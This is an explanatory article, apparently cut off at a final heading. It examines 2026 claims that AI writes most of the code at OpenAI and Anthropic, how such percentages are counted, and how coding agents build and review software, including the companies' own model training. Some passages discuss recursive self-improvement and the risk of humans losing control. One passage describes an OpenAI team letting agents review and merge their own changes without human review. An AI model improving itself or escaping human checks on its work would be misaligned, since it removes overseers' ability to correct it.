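# AI writing most of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic

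## What did Axios report, and where did its claims come from?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large language models, the kind of AI behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both also sell tools that write software, and their own staff use them. In the first months of 2026, people at both companies announced that AI wrote most or all of their code. This matters more at these companies than it would at a bank, because some of that code trains, tests and runs the next generation of models. Some journalists therefore took the announcements as a sign that AI had begun to build AI. Axios, an American news site, published a prominent version of this view in April 2026.

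Programmers first used language models by asking a chatbot for a short piece of code, copying the answer into their own files and fixing what did not work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates this stage at the company to 2023–2025 and the spread of coding agents there to 2025–2026. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats until a task is done. Anthropic's is called Claude Code and OpenAI's is called Codex. The engineer describes a result, and the agent works towards it, sometimes for hours. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) used the phrase "Humans steer. Agents execute." to describe work on an OpenAI product in which Codex had written every line.

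On a large software project, new code goes through a pull request, a proposed change that shows line by line what it would add and remove. An engineer or an agent prepares it, reviewers look it over, and automatic tests run on it. Once it is approved, someone merges it into the shared codebase that everyone else builds on. At Anthropic, instances of Claude now do much of the reviewing, though a human still approves, according to Fortune (2026). A pull request can correct one spelling mistake or add a whole feature, so the number someone submits indicates how busy they are but is a poor measure of how much they have built.

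Recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems designing and building their own successors without needing people, with each generation better than the last at making the next. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a newsletter article from March 2026, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Coding agents do not amount to recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many observers see a great distance between the two, because human engineers still organise, direct and evaluate the agents' work.

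### The column

In an Axios *Behind the Curtain* column of 29 April 2026, headlined "We've been warned", Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen listed six facts about AI that they said all came from the past 60 days. The third was that OpenAI and Anthropic "say their most powerful AI coding models are now building themselves". The other five were not about code. AI had become the fastest-growing product category in history. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the general public. AI companies were disclosing less as their models grew more powerful. Public resentment was rising, and attackers had twice targeted the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors, fearing that AI would replace software products, had taken $2 trillion off the value of software companies.

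Lower down, a paragraph that opens "AI is now building AI" supplies the support for this. It contains five claims:

- Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in late January that "pretty much 100%" of the code written inside Anthropic was AI-generated.
- Anthropic's official position is "We build Claude with Claude."
- A senior researcher at OpenAI has publicly said that he no longer writes code by hand.
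- OpenAI's chief scientist has set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher.
- An Anthropic co-founder expects a decision between 2027 and 2030 on letting AI improve itself recursively, a step he called "the ultimate risk".

Axios (2026) also ran a shorter version that morning in its newsletter, Axios AM. The newsletter kept the article's boldest line, about models building themselves, but cut the paragraph supporting it, which subscribers could see only by clicking through.

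### "Pretty much 100%"

Cherny's figure comes from a post on X, and Nolan (2026) reported it for Fortune on 29 January in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. Cherny was replying to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *No longer writing code*, an article on devby.io, quotes the opening of the reply, in which Cherny offered "directional answers" to some of Karpathy's questions and began with the kind of people his team hires. The figure came up in a conversation about how engineering work was changing, and Anthropic had not released a measurement.

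The post made two claims that deserve different amounts of trust. The first was about Cherny's own work, which he was in a position to know. He said Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, that he no longer made even small edits by hand, and that he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. The second claim was that the figure for everyone else at Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". A company spokesperson gave Fortune a lower company-wide figure of between 70% and 90%, which would leave people writing up to 30% of whatever Anthropic was counting.

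The same article reported that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, which makes the near-100% claim harder to accept. Cherny's team makes Claude Code and had adopted agents earlier and more completely than most, so it would be odd if AI wrote a larger share of the code in the rest of the company. Both numbers could still be right if one described new code and the other described the whole codebase, including old code. Neither Cherny nor the spokesperson specified which they meant.

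VandeHei and Allen quoted the 100% figure but left out the range, which was easy to find by then. *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) had repeated the range on 13 February, more than ten weeks before the column. In March, TIME reported that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code used in developing future models, and Transformer quoted that passage. TIME's report would have supported the column better than Cherny's post, because it concerns the code used to make new models, which is what matters to a claim about AI building AI.

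The spokesperson's figure is the more reliable of the two company-wide numbers, because Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains nothing by understating how much its own engineers rely on it. A later figure is consistent with the spokesperson's. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, three months after TIME's report, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code.

People were still part of the process Cherny described. In a podcast interview, which *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) covered in February, he explained that he still checked the code. He did not think engineers could yet be "totally hands-off", especially with software that many people run, because somebody has to make sure that it is correct and safe. Karpathy had warned that models make subtle conceptual errors, overcomplicate their code and leave unused pieces of it in place.

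### "We build Claude with Claude"

Axios presented this sentence as Anthropic's official position, which overstates the status of a line in a product announcement. Anthropic published it in the announcement of Claude Opus 4.6, where it opens a section called "First impressions". *Claude Opus 4.6 debuts as Anthropic targets 'vibe working' shift* (Shah, 2026) implies that the announcement went out on Thursday 5 February 2026. The next sentence of the announcement explains that Anthropic's engineers write code with Claude Code every day and try every new model on their own work first. The passage then describes how well the new model handles hard tasks. So the slogan means that people at Anthropic use Claude to build Claude. It includes no figure for Claude's share of the code and no claim that the model works alone.

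On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) made a stronger claim, that the new model was the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". VandeHei and Allen did not quote this in their detailed paragraph, but it is the nearest thing to a source for their line that OpenAI's models "are now building themselves", though the wording differs a good deal. OpenAI listed what the model had done, and in nearly every case an employee had set it to work. Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns in it. Engineers used Codex to find out why users were seeing odd errors, and to adapt the software that connects the model to its tools. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching rules, ran them over the session logs and produced a report.

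That helped with building the model, and OpenAI's staff said it had sped them up considerably, but it is still some way from a model building itself. Headlines saying that Codex had built itself were already appearing on the day of the launch. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called them an overstatement that same day and pointed out that ordinary software firms were using AI for similar jobs, such as managing deployments, debugging and handling test results.

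Transformer's *Going in blind* quoted the two companies' statements one after the other on 6 February, before Axios did, and concluded that the age of recursive self-improvement looked increasingly close.

### The researcher who stopped writing code

The column's only source on how much code AI writes at OpenAI is one unnamed person. The most likely candidate is Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with a popular account on X. When asked what percentage of his coding AI did, Roon answered, "100%, I don't write code anymore." Nolan reported the reply in the same January article as Cherny's post. eWeek's *Anthropic, OpenAI Engineers Say AI Now Writes 100% of Their Code* quoted a second post at greater length, in which Roon called programming a "requisite pain" and was glad to see it end.

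The match with Roon is good, but Axios gave no name and nobody has confirmed it. Fortune and eWeek both called Roon a researcher, The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* called him a developer, and none of the three described him as senior. The other candidate is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a March interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he said that people at the company no longer spent their time editing code. A year earlier he had typed everything himself, without even autocomplete, but The Decoder reported that AI now did over a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week of coding. However, VandeHei and Allen mention "OpenAI's chief scientist" separately two sentences after "a senior researcher", so they probably meant two different people.

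If the source was Roon, readers were not told, so they could not know that he was using a pseudonym or look up what else he had written. Roon also predicted that many developers would soon admit they no longer fully understood the code they were submitting. He expected this lack of understanding to lead to failures that are harder to debug, though he thought people would fix them in the end.

One person's habits, whoever that person was, cannot establish that "the same pattern holds at OpenAI". At about that time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company-wide share of code written by AI at roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

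### 2028 and "the ultimate risk"

The last two claims concern the future. Pachocki gave the 2028 date on an OpenAI livestream in autumn 2025. The Information reported that he expected AI systems to be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On a livestream that year, Altman also spoke of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Axios had already reported this in January 2026, in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.

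VandeHei and Allen correctly called 2028 a target, but they put it directly after the words "This is only the beginning", so readers could mistake OpenAI's plan for the next stage of something already under way. The target is evidence of what OpenAI intends and is spending money on, but not evidence that it can be done by then. "Fully autonomous" may also overstate OpenAI's goal, since the company later described the system it is aiming for as one that works "under human supervision".

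The unnamed Anthropic co-founder is Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist. Robert Booth interviewed him for the Guardian in December 2025, and the digital newsstand Magzter carries the text as *ULTIMATE RISK AI PIONEER WARNS OF DANGER OF HUMANS LOSING CONTROL*. It includes both the phrase "ultimate risk" and the 2030 deadline. Kaplan said that humanity would have to decide *whether* to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. VandeHei and Allen changed his meaning slightly when they wrote that he "anticipates a decision to allow" it, which a reader could easily take as a forecast that the answer will be yes. Kaplan left the answer open. He thought the step might set off a beneficial intelligence explosion or might be the moment people lose control, and he called on governments and society to take part in the choice.

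### What was new in April

Kaplan's interview, Cherny's post, Roon's replies and the "Claude with Claude" announcement all date from before 28 February, which was 60 days before 29 April. VandeHei and Allen themselves dated Cherny's remark to late January. Of the claims in the paragraph, only the 2028 target was repeated within those 60 days, by Pachocki in March. The recent news in the column was the attacks on Altman's home, the restricted release of Mythos and the rise of Anthropic's annualised revenue to $30 billion.

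The paragraph on AI building AI contained no first-hand reporting. VandeHei and Allen gathered public statements, nearly all by people who work for the two companies, and added their own conclusion. That is normal for a column, but it means the paragraph doesn't independently confirm the statements it repeats. Axios did its own reporting on the subject the following week. On 7 May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) carried an interview with Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, who put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

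## What does it mean that AI wrote 80 or 90 percent of a company's code?

In early 2026, people at Anthropic gave figures for their company ranging from 70% to "pretty much 100%". Some of them may have been speaking imprecisely, but they could also have been counting different things. An AI-written share is the amount of code attributed to AI divided by the total amount of code being considered. Both amounts depend on choices about what to count, which people quoting the percentage rarely mention.

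### What goes into the count

A company can measure AI's share of its code by lines or by pull requests, and counting pull requests usually gives the higher number. Anthropic has a dashboard that shows business customers how much of their code came from Claude Code. Under its published rules, a pull request counts as AI-assisted if it contains at least one line written with Claude Code. If an engineer types 400 lines and Claude adds one more, the pull request counts, although the engineer wrote more than 99% of its lines.

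The percentage also depends on which code is counted. Counting only merged code is fairly strict, because it leaves out a lot of what agents write, such as scripts that someone runs once, experiments that never leave a researcher's own folder, and drafts. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Claude Code while making a 10-line pull request. The number of accepted lines would then be 20 times the number that reached the codebase. Anthropic's dashboard also counts accepted lines, and it does not subtract lines that the user deletes later.

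Code doesn't show who wrote it, so the dashboard's software infers authorship by matching lines. When someone merges a pull request, the software extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. Claude gets no credit for earlier work. The software then compares the added lines with what Claude produced in those sessions, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capitalization. It doesn't count blank lines or lines containing only brackets.

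Code that developers have edited is harder to attribute, so the dashboard uses a cut-off. If developers have changed Claude's code by more than 20%, the dashboard counts none of it as Claude's. Otherwise, it counts all of it as Claude's, even if a developer's small correction was the difficult part.

Ordinary programs, rather than people or language models, write some of the files in a codebase. They generate lock files, which record the exact version of every outside component a project uses, and can expand a short specification into a lot of code. The dashboard excludes both. A company that includes them in the total will report a lower AI share, unless it counts everything that people did not type as AI-written, which raises the share.

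Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which announced the feature, describes the calculation as conservative because it includes only code where the company is highly confident that Claude Code was involved. Missed matches do lower the count, but the 20% rule raises it by crediting Claude with whole passages that people have partly rewritten.

### Anthropic's 80%

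Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025. The 80% figure is the best defined from either company, because Anthropic defines it in a footnote as the share of lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude.

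The company's leaders had been giving estimates of 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code, according to the same footnote. Anthropic also gives two reasons to think its own measurement is too low. First, its attribution software has gaps, so some of Claude's lines go uncredited. Second, the uncredited lines include auto-generated code and other material that no person typed. The internal count therefore follows a different rule from the customer dashboard, which discards such files before calculating anything. The footnote doesn't cover how the internal software treats code that an engineer has edited, or how far back it looks for a match.

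The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported both numbers, with the leaders' estimate in the headline and the measured 80% in the text.

An invented example shows how much the counting rules alone can change the percentage. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines of code in a month, and its software attributes 80,000 of them to an agent. The agent wrote another 5,000 that the software missed, ordinary programs generated 12,000, and people typed the remaining 3,000.

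| Rule (illustrative figures) | Calculation | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed lines, out of all merged lines | 80,000 ÷ 100,000 | 80% |
| Attributed lines, leaving out auto-generated files | 80,000 ÷ 88,000 | 91% |
| All lines that no person typed | 97,000 ÷ 100,000 | 97% |

The first rule is close to the one behind Anthropic's published figure, and the second resembles the customer dashboard's. The third is probably closest to what engineers mean when they say they no longer write code, though it credits AI with the output of ordinary programs that existed long before language models. Suppose the agent also wrote 100,000 lines of scripts and experiments that nobody merged. If those lines are counted too, the first rule gives 180,000 lines out of 200,000, or 90%. So Anthropic's measured figure and its leaders' estimate could both be right.

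Claude probably wrote much of the unattributed fifth of the code without credit, and ordinary programs probably generated much of the rest, judging by a rough calculation from Anthropic's output figures. The company says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had typed a fifth of that, the typical engineer would have been typing 60% more code than they merged in total in 2024, while also directing agents that produced four times as much as they typed. That is hard to believe, particularly when some employees report having typed no code for months.

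The check is rough. It combines a company-wide figure with one for a typical engineer, and it can't show that humans write almost none of the code. An engineer who typed as much code as in 2024 would still account for one line in eight, or 12.5%.

### OpenAI and Google

The evidence for OpenAI's supposed 80% is much weaker. The Next Web took the figure from a Business Insider report of Greg Brockman's remarks at a Sequoia Capital conference. The investment firm held the event for founders and researchers on 20 April, according to its *AI Ascent 2026*. The recording came out on 30 April, and the news stories followed.

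In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), a transcript of the conversation, the interviewer asks how startup founders should build when the models keep getting better. Brockman advised them to embrace the tools, and said that during December coding agents had gone from writing "20% of your code to writing 80% of your code". He was telling a room of founders what the tools could now do for them. This seems to be the remark behind the headlines. If so, the 80% figure was not a measurement of OpenAI's codebase.

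In a podcast early that month, Brockman had used the same two numbers differently, to describe what models are able to do. According to The Next Web, he said models had gone from handling roughly 20% of typical engineering tasks to roughly 80%. A company could have a model capable of 80% of its engineering tasks and still, out of habit or caution, let it write only a tenth of the code.

When asked about OpenAI's own code on another podcast, Brockman gave no percentage and said "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI, according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. The Next Web thought this fitted a loose sense of the claim better than a count of lines. In the loose sense, AI plays some part in most coding work, from autocomplete to drafts that people then revise. Brockman's answer could also mean that nobody at OpenAI counts the lines AI writes.

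Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Pragya Misra revealed that Codex writes nearly 80% of company’s code* attributes a company-wide figure to another member of OpenAI's staff. An 80% share is plausible given this statement and what OpenAI's engineers say about their work. But without a rule for what counts, nobody can treat it as the same measurement as Anthropic's 80%.

Google has given figures for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic. In October 2024, more than a quarter of Google's new code came from AI, according to *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts the share at around 30% in 2025. It was 50% by that autumn, and in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced 75%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). IT Brief UK quotes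 Pichai as saying the code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", so the figure measures how much of the code AI drafted, and people are still responsible for accepting it.

The trend at Google is more useful than the level, provided that Google measured the share the same way each time. Even then, the trend doesn't show how the work has changed, because both half a line of autocomplete and a feature that an agent built overnight count as AI-generated code. Semafor reports that engineers used to write prompts for AI to complete and now supervise groups of agents.

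Anthropic may be slightly ahead of Google, but we can't establish that by comparing Anthropic's figure of more than 80% with Google's 75%. In the invented example, changing only how auto-generated files were treated moved the share by 11 percentage points, more than the gap between 75% and 80%.

Adoption targets also make comparison harder. Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of 2026. Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer cited by The Next Web, argued that companies tend to produce internal AI productivity numbers to hit adoption targets, and that outsiders cannot audit them. An engineer with a target for AI use has a reason to give the agent small jobs that would be quicker to do by hand. Anthropic says it does not reward its staff for lines of code, which removes one such pressure. But its engineers still have reasons to use Claude wherever they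 can, because they are also testing a product the company sells.

### Did Amodei's forecast come true?

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant, which caused most of the later argument.

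If he meant software in general, the forecast was badly wrong. The six months ended in September 2025, and that autumn AI was writing 50% of the code even at Google, which builds its own frontier models. The Information asked Claude about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but its estimates would have to be far too low for the forecast to have been right.

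Some individual projects had reached 90% by then. Willison (2025), in *Armin Ronacher*, highlighted one because the person reporting it did not sell AI tools. Ronacher, who created the widely used web framework Flask, estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one infrastructure component at a new company, and warned that systems built this way can look correct while behaving unpredictably. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the AI startup Julius, told The Information that 90% would not surprise him for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users interact with. He was counting code that AI had only drafted, a looser rule than any in the table above.

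Amodei defended the forecast as true of Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects his statements. In September, he put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". In October, he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

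Redwood Research thought the true average was much lower. It estimated from these statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees that AI was writing about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. If all code of any use was counted, including scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The forecast therefore failed for merged code but may have come true for all useful code, though that share depends on what one counts and is hard to measure.

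These were one outside group's estimates, but Anthropic's later figures fit them. Redwood Research expected reaching 90%, on a reasonable definition, to take 9 to 15 months from the original prediction. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of merged lines, so it had still not announced 90% under its own published counting rule. It could well have passed 90% if auto-generated files were excluded. Either way, Amodei was right that AI's share would rise, but his date was too early by months at least.

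Redwood Research read "three to six months" as a central guess of about four and a half months, which would give the prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. Such forecasts should fail fairly often, so missing the date was not a serious fault. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei later said the prediction had come true, without clearly correcting himself, when he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast. It asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document and explain exactly what it measured. The footnote in *When AI builds itself* did much of this about eight months later.

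The twelve-month part of the prediction is harder to judge because Amodei said only that it "may" happen, a word that Redwood Research noted people often leave out. When the year ended in March 2026, the press was still reporting 70% to 90%, which is short of "essentially all" on any ordinary reading. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right, but that his main mistake was oversimplifying.

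### Why a high share doesn't mean that AI has replaced the work

If AI writes 90% of the code, that doesn't imply that people do a tenth of the work they used to do, or that each of them gets ten times as much done. The reason is partly arithmetic. If a team's output of code rises by a factor of M while its members type as many lines as before, the AI-written share is 1 − 1/M, even though nobody has handed over any typing.

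Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that code merged per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second (Kwa 2026). If everyone had kept typing code at the old rate and AI had written the rest, the AI-written share would have been 60%, then 83%, then 87.5%. Anthropic's engineers report typing much less than they used to, so this isn't a description of the company. But you can't tell from the share alone whether engineers are typing less or typing as much as before while AI adds more code.

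Some of the additional code is work that nobody would have done by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR: a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for following long agent runs, and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such work has some value, but it raises the AI-written share without replacing anything a person was doing before. Redwood Research made a similar argument about low-value code that takes little effort to write. One reader of its post objected that good engineers keep poor code out of what they merge, so a 90% share of merged code ought to mean a large gain. That objection addresses bad code, but it applies less to sound code that wasn't much needed.

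AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, researchers randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI for. The ten developers who completed tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate and calls it "sketchy". At that rate, if an agent and an engineer each did half the work on a project, the agent would write 65% of the lines. The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may be more or less wordy. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's output figures by more than a factor of about two.

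Much of engineering and research produces no code. Kwa assumes in his calculations that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the middle of the answers people gave him. The other half went on thinking, writing, experiments and talking to colleagues, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure any of that, even if it reaches 100%. Even within coding, an engineer might spend a day working out why a service keeps failing and then ask an agent for the three-line fix, which would count as entirely AI-written.

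Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90% of Anthropic's code would less than double its engineers' productivity. Amodei did not expect it to shrink his workforce. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that when Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers". He said they edit Claude's code, write the hardest 10% themselves, or supervise a group of models.

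## How is code written and checked at the two companies?

A few years ago, an engineer who noticed that some of a project's tests had started to fail would have read the error messages, found the fault and typed a correction. At Anthropic or OpenAI now, the engineer is more likely to give the problem to an agent and read the resulting pull request.

### From a request to a merged change

A language model can only produce text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to open files and run programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's harness, which sends the model the engineer's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation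 back. This can happen hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer, which ends its turn.

Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when Claude Code is asked to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. If the tests still fail, the new errors go into the conversation and the model tries something else. An agent can correct a mistake this way only if a test or some other check reveals it. Otherwise, it may finish with the mistake still in the code.

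For a larger change, the engineer can ask for a plan first. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the codebase and proposes an approach but cannot edit the source files. The engineer can also choose how closely to supervise the work, from approving every edit and command to letting the agent work without approval while a classifier blocks actions that look risky.

Long tasks are difficult because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets close to the limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, and early instructions can disappear. Engineers therefore keep lasting rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Lopopolo describes how an OpenAI team first tried putting everything in one enormous instruction file, which left less room for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about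 100 lines that lists where Codex can find everything else.

People still make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to identify the decisions in each session and who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led Claude to take around ten actions. These figures cover Claude Code users in general, and Anthropic's own engineers may well delegate more.

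When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request. At Anthropic, a second group of agents reads nearly every pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a version for customers in March 2026, explains that these agents search for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. They then post one summary comment and notes on particular lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs a customer $15 to $25. Anthropic's help page *Code Review* says the findings neither approve nor block the change. At Anthropic, a person still has to approve it.

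Lopopolo's team at OpenAI went further and made human review of pull requests optional. Its engineers tell Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other agents, respond to the comments and repeat until all the agent reviewers approve. The agents often merge their own work. This was one team with an internal test product, so we can't assume that OpenAI handles the code that trains its models the same way.

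### Many agents at once, and the models of late 2025

An engineer who is waiting for one agent can start another. Each agent usually gets its own copy of the project's files, so agents don't overwrite each other's edits. Lopopolo's team also gave each copy its own running version of the product, with separate logs, so an agent could test its change without interference. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep.

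An agent can also start a subagent to do part of its task. The subagent works in a separate conversation and sends back a summary. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced teams of agents that work on different parts of a project at the same time, as Nolan reported. By June, Cherny was managing a few hundred agents in a morning and sometimes thousands in a day, according to Lichtenberg's *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (2026). Cherny said that another Claude now writes the prompts in most Claude Code sessions. At OpenAI, Pachocki described the job similarly in March, saying "you manage a group of Codex agents", as quoted in Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore*.

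Many programmers say their work changed at the end of 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on software developer Martin Fowler's website, dates the change to November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at about the same time. The post quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that made much harder coding problems solvable. It also quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. The Christmas break also gave people who had been too busy time to try the new models.

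A small improvement in accuracy could make such a difference because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. In a 100-step task where any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.7% of the time would succeed 74% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but an engineer would watch the first agent closely and could leave the second alone for a while.

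Usage data fits this account. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while more sessions involved running software, analysing data and writing documents. Some of that shift probably came from new kinds of users, since managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups.

The best-known examples of fast coding with AI come from people with unusual advantages. Cherny's team built Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for non-programmers, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Jared Sumner used Claude agents to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in another programming language. It took six days, and Cherny said a human team would have needed about a year. Lichtenberg warned businesses against expecting the same, because Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone else.

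Engineers still have to supervise some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that succeeded.

### Building the models with the models

Making a language model requires a lot of software that customers never see. Some of it spreads training across thousands of chips and restarts jobs that fail. Other programs run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic examined its researchers' more open-ended sessions with Claude from early 2026, and these included working out why a training run kept crashing and why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. So "We build Claude with Claude" covers the software used to make models as well as the products Anthropic sells.

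In one case Anthropic describes, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some pasted text. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

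This task suited an agent particularly well because there were many settings to try, each trial had a clear result, and stopping the crashes was obviously worthwhile. The crashes were still a real problem in model training, and someone less patient could easily have missed the cause.

The other case was a large clean-up in April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of API errors, which occur when one program's request to another goes wrong. The errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, because fixing other people's bugs means learning a lot of unfamiliar code. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without Claude, so it made the company's software more reliable but didn't save anyone four years of work.

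OpenAI's main example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called "instrumental in creating itself". Codex helped debug the training run, proposed fixes and built applications that let researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from its predecessors'. Engineers used it to find out why the system rarely reused stored computation, a problem that makes a model slower and more expensive to run. During the launch, it adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

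Codex also helped interpret the tests. The new model behaved so differently from earlier ones that the trial data contained many puzzling results. A data scientist used Codex to build new ways to process and display the data, and Codex then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. But none of OpenAI's examples involves the model deciding what kind of successor to build or how to train it.

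By September, agents were part of how OpenAI ran its research day to day. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments would not run, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The number of questions in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI had not found that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people.

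In March 2026, Pachocki trusted AI with his experiments but would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. A bad design can pass every test and cause trouble only months later, when people try to build on it, so the agent gets no error message to learn from.

### A product with no hand-written code

Lopopolo's team tested how much agents could build if people were not allowed to write code. It started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including the product, its tests, its documentation and the tools for running it. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, and they merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

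The engineers spent their time making the project easier for agents to work on. Progress was slow at first, because Codex lacked tools and clear instructions. When it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it. Agents couldn't read decisions made in chat threads, so the team moved those decisions into files alongside the code. It also set strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others, and enforced them with automatic checks. Lopopolo says teams usually put off this sort of structure until they have hundreds of engineers.

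Codex copied bad patterns as readily as good ones. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". That became too much work, so the engineers wrote down their preferences as rules. Background agents now look for code that breaks the rules and open small pull requests to correct it. A person can review most of these in less than a minute.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The team did not build a version by hand to compare, and the product was new, so there was no old code to understand or avoid breaking. He also cautions that the agents' ability to take a feature from a single prompt to a merged change depends heavily on the tools built for this repository. Because the project had run for only five months, he does not know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

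### How good is the code?

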